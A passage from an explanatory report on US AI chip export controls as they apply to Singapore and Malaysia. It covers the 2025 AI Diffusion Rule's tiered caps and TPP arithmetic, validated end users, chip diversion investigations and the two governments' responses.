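# Singapore, Malaysia and the diversion of US AI chips: the 2025 caps, the smuggling investigations and the permit rules

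## Singapore and Malaysia as hosts and transit points for AI chips

Singapore and Malaysia, neighbouring trading countries in South-east Asia, have together become one of the main places in Asia to build data centres, the warehouses of servers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Those servers depend on specialised processors called AI chips, and the leading suppliers are the American companies Nvidia and AMD. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, but US officials believe that some reach China anyway, and they count Singapore and Malaysia among the most likely routes. They call this diversion, meaning the delivery of a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared or authorised.

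Governments have tried several remedies since the start of 2025. The United States published limits on how many advanced chips each country could receive, never enforced them, and replaced them with a licence requirement in November 2026. Malaysia began to require a permit for US AI chips leaving the country, and Singapore prosecutors brought fraud charges over the sale of servers. All of these measures depend on laws under which the United States claims authority over goods made, sold and used entirely outside its borders.

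### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how these controls work. BIS sets technical parameters for the items it wants to control and gives each a number on a control list. Whether a seller needs a licence, which is the government's permission for a transaction, depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people subject to additional licence requirements.

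The outcome of an application depends heavily on the review policy for that kind of sale. Under a "presumption of denial", regulators refuse the application unless the applicant produces enough evidence to overcome the presumption. Under a "presumption of approval", they approve it by default. Case-by-case review falls between the two and has no declared default.

Nvidia designs its H200 processor, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a server assembler and then to a buyer in Singapore without entering the United States. US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule. According to GAO, the rule covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it (or a major component of that plant)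 is a product of such technology. Advanced chip factories use American design software and manufacturing equipment, so in practice the rule covers the leading AI chips wherever they are made.

AI chips in Singapore and Malaysia could be subject to US rules without every sale needing a US licence. Until November 2026, leaving aside limits that BIS never enforced, an ordinary Singapore distributor could buy a thousand H200s from abroad without one. Sending those chips on to Shenzhen is a reexport, the sending of an item subject to US controls from one foreign country to another, and needs a US licence even though the seller, the buyer and the goods are all outside the United States. Selling them to another company inside Singapore is an "in-country transfer", which can also need a licence if the buyer has a Chinese parent.

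So the check fell on the second step, which was often taken by a company that BIS had never examined, in a country where American officers cannot raid a warehouse. BIS can put such a company on the Entity List, which cuts it off from future supplies, and the US Justice Department can prosecute people within its reach. More immediate action depends on local police and customs officers, who enforce their own country's laws.

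The first seller's duties are also limited, because several of the rules apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden destination or user. BIS publishes lists of "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before shipping, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the knowledge standard limits companies' liability for the end use of what they export. A manufacturer that sells to a plausible distributor, asks reasonable questions and gets false answers is in a fairly strong legal position. The offence worth pursuing is then the false answers, and whoever gave them may be several sales away from the manufacturer.

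### Which chips China can buy

BIS released the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They covered chips above set performance levels, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced semiconductors. BIS said it would review licence applications for China under a presumption of denial. Its stated concern was military, as advanced computing could help China model nuclear explosions, design weapons and conduct surveillance.

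The controls covered Nvidia's two best data-centre chips at the time, the A100 and H100, so the company made versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia got these below the threshold by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS extended the controls to these chips in October 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20, which had less computing power but fast memory. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well. In August it approved sales of the H20 and of AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.

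In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also extended the licence requirement to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The requirement applies to these companies anywhere in the world, so it covers a Chinese company that opens a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A control based only on the shipping destination would not cover that case. BIS gave as its reason the prospect of such companies "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training AI models. It widened the foreign direct product rule in the same way, so that the rule applies when one of these companies is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the end user.

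The 2023 extension applied based on who received the chip, so it did not clearly cover a Malaysian company that bought chips lawfully and rented them over a network to a customer in China. The November 2026 rule now regulates this practice, known as remote access.

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the subsidiary is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an enforcement gap of about 18 months may have allowed Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's newest chips without licences, but Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does describe a lack of clarity after May 2025, when BIS had announced the end of the January 2025 rule but had not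 yet removed it from the regulations.

The largest loosening came on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP, the US measure of a chip's computing power, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's published speed for the H200 is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800 (1,979 × 8). AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have set the limit with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200's Hopper generation, is far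 over the limit at about 36,000.

Even chips that qualify face strict conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its remote users. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil, so chips made in Taiwan must go to the United States before they can go to China. AsiaOne adds that the arrangement put a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the United States.

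The presumption of denial still applied to chips above the limits, reexports to China from third countries, and sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. As a result, a Chinese company could apply through Nvidia for H200s shipped from the United States and have a real chance of approval, but an application to send it the same chips from a Singapore warehouse would face a presumption of denial.

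Few of the chips that the US approved for China arrived at first. Records from a US House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, was also slowing imports by issuing licences one case at a time. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

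Nvidia then sold US$2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. US$2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is US$4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price, so either most of that stock had not yet been booked as sales or the count is too high.

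At the end of 2026, a company in mainland China has no ordinary legal way to buy a Blackwell chip, and its access to the older H200 depends on the American and Chinese governments and on a supplier that has stopped shipping. Demand for computing power in China is still growing, so these limits create a motive for diversion. The motive is clearest for Blackwell, because the US almost entirely refuses to allow its sale to China. H200 smugglers would now be evading Chinese import policy as well as American export policy.

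### Why the data centres came

Singapore was the region's data-centre hub well before the present demand for AI. It has submarine cables, stable government, and the regional offices of many of the companies that buy computing, but it is short of land and electricity. It covers about 735 square kilometres and generates nearly all its power from imported natural gas. By 2020 data centres were using about 7% of its electricity. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019. It reopened applications in 2022 as a competition, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of capacity, measured by the electricity a data centre can draw, among four proposals. In a 2024 plan, the government promised at least 300 megawatts more, compared with an existing total of about 1,400 megawatts.

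Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, with two road links to it and far more land. A server there is close enough that users in Singapore notice almost no delay. Operators that could not build in Singapore built in Johor, at first largely to serve the same customers. AI then expanded the market, because training a model does not require a server near the user and a site with land and power can attract customers from much further away. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology companies looking for land and electricity across the region.

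Approved data-centre investment in Malaysia was RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4% of all investment approved that year. In the first half of 2026 alone it was RM95.8 billion (about US$23 billion), or 43.9% of the total, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Malaysia's data-centre capacity had reached 1.4 gigawatts by November 2026. By industry estimates, about half of that served the Chinese market. Singapore had roughly the same total capacity two years earlier.

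Approved investment is only planned, and some of the money may never arrive. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports 117 approved projects, some running and others still under construction. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total investment attracted since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion.

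There are also signs of slowing. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, gives a combined figure of RM123.5 billion for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. If the two series are comparable, the third quarter brought in about RM28 billion, down from an average of RM48 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. In November, with new US controls expected, banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects had stalled. One investment banker worried that without the chips, a data centre would have no computing to sell.

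### Easy trade, honest and otherwise

Both countries depend on trade and impose few formalities on it. Singapore charges customs duty on only a few goods, such as alcohol, tobacco and vehicles. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and its regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users, Teoh reports. "Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments," the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026, adding that the government wanted to make sure companies followed the rules.

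Most of the business this attracts is legitimate. A multinational can buy servers for six countries through one Singapore office. A distributor can hold stock in Singapore before it knows which customer in the region will want it, and goods can pass through on their way elsewhere (transshipment) without long delays at the port. The fact that a chip leaves Singapore or Malaysia a week after it arrives is not, on its own, evidence of diversion.

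The same arrangements suit someone who wants to hide a chip's destination. Each resale puts another company between the American supplier and the end user, and each company may know only its own supplier and customer. An import licence would have created an official record of who received the chips and for what purpose. Without one, the authorities have to reconstruct the journey from invoices, customs declarations and visits to data centres. Malaysia was doing this in November 2026, when its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country, and if so whether lawfully.

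### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would cap chip exports to most countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.
- **27 February 2025:** Singapore prosecutors charge three men with fraud, alleging that they misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up.
- **April 2025:** The United States requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China.
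- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **July 2025:** Malaysia begins to require a permit for US AI chips leaving the country.
- **August 2025:** BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirms that Chinese-owned companies need licensed supply wherever they operate.
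- **August 2026:** The first H200s arrive in China under Beijing's own import licences.
- **12 November 2026:** Singapore authorities say they received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of companies including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The same day, Malaysia's trade minister says the government is considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).
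- **17 November 2026:** Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.
- **19 November 2026:** The rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.
- **December 2026:** The new rule is in force while BIS takes public comments on it, until 19 January 2027.

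## The limits the January 2025 rule set for the two countries

Until 2025 the United States did not cap the number of AI chips that Singapore or Malaysia could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, would have introduced a cap. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. The bureau also extended the foreign direct product rule so that the requirement covered chips made abroad.

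Much of the rule sets out exceptions to its license requirement and conditions for approving licenses. Its best-known limit, a national cap equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, covered only one of several ways to export chips to a country. The number of chips a site in Johor could receive would have depended mainly on who owned the chips.

### Why both countries fell in Tier 2

BIS sorted countries into three groups, which commentators numbered as tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and the United Kingdom. Companies based and operating there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS kept its existing restrictions on Tier 3, which was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, including China. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold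 New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also lists Cambodia, a regional neighbour of Singapore and Malaysia, in this group.

Tier 2 covered everywhere not on the lists for the other two tiers. BIS did not name Singapore or Malaysia in its country provisions, so both were in Tier 2 by default, as the law firm King & Wood Mallesons told clients in the region in *AI Race Heats Up*.

BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1: the government had to have measures in place to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in support of shared security interests. BIS published no country-by-country assessment, so there is no official statement of which criterion Singapore or Malaysia failed. The diversion criterion is a reasonable guess, because BIS wrote that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in a range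 of uncontrolled countries to buy chips, though it did not name the countries.

Tier 2 was a varied group, which is a reason not to read too much into a country's place in it. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, from the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, pointed out that the tier included both Singapore, which buys American F-35 fighter aircraft, and Yemen, where forces were attacking American tankers. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, made the same comparison. Israel and Switzerland were also in Tier 2. Every country in the tier started with the same allocation, regardless of its size, its customs service or the number of data centres it already had.

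The limits depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where its servers were. A Singapore company with a data centre in Tokyo could not use the exception for Japan, because its headquarters were in Tier 2. It also could not rent enough computing power from a Japanese company to train one of the largest models, because the Japanese company, as the buyer of the chips, had to certify that it would not provide this without permission from BIS.

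### How BIS measured a chip

BIS set the limits in TPP, so that one powerful chip would use up more of an allowance than a weaker one. The full formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically perform each second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), which is the basic arithmetic of a neural network. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2.

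If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. If it contains several processing units, their results are added together. Speeds that depend on "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros in the data, do not count, although manufacturers often advertise them.

The version of the H100 used in Nvidia's large AI servers has the same processor as the H200, and so the same 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, or 3,958 trillion with sparsity. The lower figure equals 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits because the chip runs at half the speed.

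The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, arrived at almost the same value. The market research company TrendForce reports that CSIS put the national allocation at 49,901 H100s, which implies 15,831 TPP per chip.

The limits covered data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. They also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon was high enough. An H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold. Powerful chips for other purposes, such as gaming, had a separate exception.

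### The ways a chip could arrive

The table converts each limit into H100s at 15,832 TPP a chip. Companies with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country could not use any of the routes.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s | Counts against the national allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million per country, 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after a government agreement with Washington | Up to 1,580 million per country | 99,800 | Yes |
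| Small orders | 26.9 million per owner per calendar year | 1,700 | No |
| National validated end user | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 319,900 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country | Depends on the company | No |
| Manufacture and storage | None | None | No |

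The numbers match the rounded ones in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 advanced chips. BIS seems to have started from round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP, since dividing 633 million by 40,000, or 5,064 million by 320,000, gives exactly 15,825 TPP per chip.

BIS would approve licences by default until a country reached its national allocation of 790 million TPP, and then refuse them under a "policy of denial". The allocation was a cumulative total for the three years, and chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards it. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, so a company could not reserve part of the allocation without a real sale. Licences would generally last one year. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country.

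The rule did not fully explain how exports would be counted. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that exports would count from 13 January 2025, but the regulation itself describes a total of licensed chips. Exporters did not have to apply for the new licences until May, so it is unclear how BIS would have counted earlier shipments to Singapore or Malaysia.

Two of the provisions also overlapped for an American company that wanted chips in Johor without first becoming a validated end user. A buyer based in Tier 1 could expect approval under one, but under the other the national allocation applied to any chips going to a Tier 2 country. BIS abandoned the rule before it had to decide which provision applied.

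A Tier 2 government could obtain a larger allocation by giving Washington assurances that it would protect the chips. The White House described these as agreements to align export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States. The increase could be "up to 100%", so the allocation could at most double. BIS created a list for countries that had given assurances, but the list was empty when BIS published it.

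The rule let a university or company receive small orders without a licence, up to a total of 26.9 million TPP a year. The seller had to obtain a certificate that the buyer was within its limit and send it to BIS within 30 days of the shipment. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Subsidiaries shared their ultimate parent's allowance, so a group could not increase it by setting up new companies.

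This exception fitted Singapore's trade badly. It covered only direct sales to the company that would own the chips, not sales through distributors or transfers within a country. A Singapore hospital could use it to order servers from a supplier abroad, but not to buy them from a local distributor that had them in stock.

The rule let private companies, including distributors, receive chips without a licence and outside the national allocation if they were going to develop them, make them into other products or store them for a later customer. This would have helped warehouses in Singapore and electronics factories in Malaysia. The companies could not use the chips to train AI models, and they had to keep records of how many entered and left each facility, updated at least every six months. Delivery to the final customer still needed separate authorisation.

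### Validated end users

Large data centres were meant to use a different system. BIS would vet the company that owned the chips and, if satisfied, let it receive them without a licence for each shipment. BIS called an approved company a validated end user and offered two kinds of authorisation.

A company from Malaysia, Singapore or any other country outside Tier 3 could become a national validated end user (NVEU). It needed a separate authorisation for each country where it operated. Its ceiling rose by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026, then by about 50,000 a quarter until early 2027. BIS chose these amounts to keep each company's cluster roughly 12 months, or one generation, behind the size the agency expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

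The ceiling applied separately to each company, and any number of companies could qualify in one country, so the rule set no upper limit on the computing power a Tier 2 country could host. For example, five qualifying companies in Malaysia could together have held about 1.6 million H100s in 2027, 32 times the national allocation.

BIS was inconsistent about whether Singapore and Malaysia would have to negotiate with Washington before any local company could qualify. In the application procedure, it wrote that the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting the status, but in the eligibility guidelines it made an arrangement between the two governments a condition.

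A universal validated end user (UVEU) had to be based in Tier 1, which in practice favoured the large American cloud companies. A single authorisation covered its data centres in every country outside Tier 3, but it had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. The company could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company that put the full 7% in each of Malaysia, Singapore and one other Tier 2 country would have 4% left for the other Tier 2 countries.

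BIS did not explicitly say that these chips fell outside the national allocation, although it did say so for national validated end users. But it planned to count only licensed chips, and a universal validated end user did not need a licence.

Both kinds of company had to accept detailed security conditions. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government cybersecurity standard, and an accredited assessor had to check this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another Tier 3 country could not have unescorted access.

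Some conditions would have been awkward for Malaysia's data-centre industry, which has many Chinese customers and suppliers. The owner had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from Tier 3 companies. It could have no ties to Chinese military end users and had to report almost any Chinese shareholding or debt. BIS allowed it to have Chinese customers and rent them chips for running finished models (inference), but not to train the very largest models for them.

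### What the limits would have meant for one Johor campus

YTL Power, a Malaysian utility company, has planned a 500-megawatt data-centre campus at Kulai in Johor, and announced in 2023 that it would work with Nvidia on AI computing there. The limits can be compared with the planned capacity of this real project.

Converting chips to megawatts requires some assumptions. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts a chip. Adding a tenth for networking and storage gives 1.4 kilowatts. The equivalent for the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, is close to 2 kilowatts. These figures leave out cooling because operators usually state capacity as the power available to the computers.

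American cloud companies do not publish the size of their fleets, so the last row uses an assumed fleet with computing power equal to 3 million H100s. This assumption is consistent with the White House's expectation that 7% would "likely" be hundreds of thousands of chips.

| Owner of the chips | Limit in 2027 (TPP) | If all are H100s | If all are B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with no special authorisation, given Malaysia's entire allocation | 790 million | 49,900 chips, 70 MW | 21,900 chips, 44 MW |
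| YTL, as a national validated end user | 5,064 million | 319,900 chips, 448 MW | 140,700 chips, 281 MW |
| An American cloud company, as a universal validated end user | 3,325 million | 210,000 chips, 294 MW | 92,400 chips, 185 MW |

Without special authorisations, the whole of Malaysia would have received enough H100s over three years to fill about a seventh of this campus, or enough B200s to fill about an eleventh. YTL would have had to share that allocation with every other data centre in the country that lacked an authorisation. As an NVEU, it could eventually have filled most of the site with H100s, or a little over half with B200s.

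The number of chips an American company could put in Malaysia depends on the size of its fleet. Once it owns the equivalent of about 713,000 H100s, its 7% share exceeds Malaysia's entire national allocation. With the assumed 3 million, it could put four times that allocation in Malaysia and the same number in Singapore. Several companies of that size could do this at the same time. The 7% would cover all of a company's sites in Malaysia, so any servers in Kuala Lumpur would reduce the number it could put in Kulai.

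For this purpose, the owner of the chips mattered, not the owner of the building. YTL could have rented space to an American company with a universal authorisation if it met the relevant security conditions. But YTL could not have run the chips for that company, because BIS required a separate operator to hold a universal authorisation too, and Malaysian companies were not eligible for one.

CSIS objected, according to TrendForce, that the limits could effectively shrink as hardware improved. The B200 column shows that they would have shrunk in chips and megawatts, since the same allocation covers fewer than half as many B200s as H100s. The total computing power would have stayed the same, because BIS fixed the limit in TPP. But the two countries would have fallen behind others, since the national allocation did not grow while companies elsewhere were building much larger clusters.

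CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also rejected the argument that the rule mattered little because most data centres were in the United States and Tier 1 countries. It noted that Malaysia had been on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. The worked example supports that concern for data centres that Malaysian companies own and run. It does so less for Malaysia as a location, because American companies could still have built there on a large scale. Under the rule, they could have imported chips much more easily than a local competitor.

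### Which limits addressed diversion

BIS wanted to stop chips from reaching China, and it also wanted the largest AI clusters to be in places where it saw a low risk of diversion or misuse. The percentage limits for universal validated end users served the second purpose. A chip that Microsoft owns and guards in Johor is unlikely to be smuggled, but it still counts towards Microsoft's 7% limit.

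The January 2025 rule also restricted the training of the most advanced models, which BIS defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations in total. A validated end user needed permission to train such a model in a Tier 2 country. Companies based in Singapore or Malaysia that applied for the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) faced a presumption of denial, unless the developer had published the weights or a published model was already as capable.

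The conditions on handling chips were meant to prevent diversion. A validated end user had to maintain a secure chain of custody for every shipment, have it inspected on arrival and report anything missing to BIS within 30 days. It also had to account for its chips twice a year. National validated end users had to hand over lists of their customers as well, and explain how they could show that the chips were still in the country.

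BIS suggested doing this with "ping times", the delay before a chip's server answers a signal from a trusted computer nearby. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. The round trip from a computer in Singapore to a server in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 26 milliseconds, while one to Johor could take one or two. The test is cheap, and a server that is further away than it should be cannot easily fake a faster reply. But the test cannot easily distinguish Johor from Singapore, and it works only while the owner keeps the server connected.

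BIS argued that the national allocation would limit diversion and encourage companies to apply for validated status. It served both purposes, but imprecisely. It would have reduced the number of chips passing through lightly examined companies, and the licence applications would have given BIS a record of each buyer. But a dishonest buyer could have used up the allocation as easily as an honest one.

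The small-order exception left a larger gap. Thirty unrelated companies, each taking its full allowance for one year, would have brought in more chips than the entire national allocation without needing a licence. BIS relied on certificates from the buyers themselves. Front companies could have concealed their common ownership and signed false certificates, although this would have left BIS with a paper trail.

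The allocation would have kept countries well behind the much larger clusters that BIS expected by 2027, but it was large enough to allow training at the level BIS considered dangerous in 2025, 10²⁶ operations. BIS wrote that the allocation would allow Tier 2 countries to develop any models short of the frontier. If one buyer had obtained all 49,900 H100s, connected them and used 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, a typical rate for large training runs, it would have reached 10²⁶ operations in about 59 days. A buyer with only the small-order allowance would have needed nearly five years.

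### From publication to non-enforcement

BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it in the Federal Register two days later. It took effect at once, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, which gave the incoming administration about four months to change or abandon it. BIS accepted comments until the same date. Validated end users had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main cybersecurity and staff-vetting conditions.

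The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, had told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The main reasons given were that the requirements would have burdened American companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

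BIS promised a formal rescission and a replacement, which came only in November 2026. But the practical effect for Singapore and Malaysia was immediate, and no exporter ever had to apply for a share of either country's 790 million TPP.

The administration was still concerned about diversion when it dropped the caps. On the same day, BIS issued guidance to American companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion and warned of the possible consequences of letting US chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models.

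## How the two countries responded to the limits

Exporters had four months between the publication of the AI Diffusion Rule and its compliance date. Singapore and Malaysia used that time to ask Washington for access to chips, and mostly avoided criticising the caps in public. Their ministers also had to answer suspicions of smuggling and explain where earlier chips had gone. In late January 2025, the United States was reportedly investigating whether Nvidia chips had reached China through intermediaries in Singapore.

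### Singapore asks for "adequate access"

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry passed on Nvidia's assurance that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any US export-controlled chips from Singapore (*Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips*, 2025). The ministry said on 1 February that it expected US companies like Nvidia to comply with US export controls and Singapore's laws.

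Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, gave the government's fullest statement on the caps when he answered questions in parliament on 18 February. Jamus Lim, an opposition MP, asked whether the government was trying to move Singapore into Tier 1. Tan did not say that it was. According to the ministry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), he said that Washington had not communicated any requirements for changing tiers, and that the government's objective was "adequate access to AI compute" for local and international companies.

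Tan expected to get this access through the validated end user system. In follow-up answers, which the ministry published as *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), he said most of the demand for advanced chips came from American cloud companies such as Meta, Amazon and Google. He said Singapore would work with them on applications for the universal authorisation and support local companies that applied for the national one. He told MPs that chips imported under either would not count towards the cap.

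Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, played down the classification, saying it was in Tier 2 "in good company with about 150 other countries". He would not discuss the number of chips or whether the cap was a constraint, because he did not want to compromise Singapore's negotiating position. As a result, there is no official estimate of how much the cap would have harmed the country.

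Another of Tan's figures allows a rough estimate of how many Nvidia chips Singapore received. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia billed 22% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but goods physically shipped there made up less than 1%. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was about US$35.1 billion, so Singapore received less than US$351 million of its products. If each chip, with its share of the server, cost US$30,000, that was at most 11,700 chips. A year of deliveries at that maximum rate would have used up almost all of Singapore's three-year allocation of 49,900 H100s. But some of these chips were for American cloud companies, so the cap would have caused a serious shortage only if BIS had been slow to authorise those companies or if local demand had grown quickly.

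In return, Singapore offered limited cooperation. Tan said the country had no legal obligation to enforce export controls that other countries imposed unilaterally, outside the multilateral regimes that Singapore's own law follows. But he said it would investigate companies that used deception to evade controls, and its customs service would help American investigators as far as the law allowed. In April, Singapore Customs (2025) sent businesses a circular advising them to take other countries' export controls into account.

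By then chips had become part of wider trade talks. On 25 April, Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister and trade minister, spoke to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who raised concerns about chip export controls "not just to Singapore, but generally". Gan described Singapore's export control system to him. *Singapore negotiating for US concessions on pharmaceuticals, chips* (Lok, 2025) reported that Gan wanted continued access to high-end AI chips and concessions on pharmaceutical exports. Gan said afterwards that the talks were "not a done deal yet".

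### Malaysia moves from concern to reassurance

Malaysia's first reaction was more openly worried. On 13 January, while the restrictions were still unconfirmed, the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, said they would definitely affect the country. His ministry was already discussing a response with MITI, according to Bernama's *MOSTI, MITI Discuss Ways To Address Possible AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025).

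Five weeks later, the government played down the caps. Liew Chin Tong, the deputy minister for investment, trade and industry, told the lower house of parliament on 19 February that they would not affect data centres for e-commerce, transactions and storage, which did not use AI chips. He conceded that Malaysia might face challenges in developing AI data centres. Newspapers reported his answer under opposite headlines. The Star ran *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* (2025), while Free Malaysia Today ran *US restrictions on AI chip exports to affect data centre development* (2025).

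Both headlines were defensible, but Liew's reassurance did not really address the question about Malaysia's prospects as a regional data-centre hub. He also said measures under the National Semiconductor Strategy would soften the effect, but that strategy supports Malaysia's own chip industry, which had no substitute for Nvidia's processors. More practically, Liew promised to negotiate with the United States and encouraged American companies in Malaysia to give the US government their views.

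Malaysia's offers to Washington concerned smuggling. On 7 February the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said the country would not let anyone exploit its position as a logistics hub for illegal activity and was committed to multilateral export controls, according to Media Selangor's *Malaysia committed to export controls, denies AI chip smuggling claims to China* (2025). In March he said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, to be sure that servers reached their intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Fortune (2025) reported that he had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules.

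Neither country announced an agreement of the kind that could have doubled its allocation.

### Which data centres were at risk

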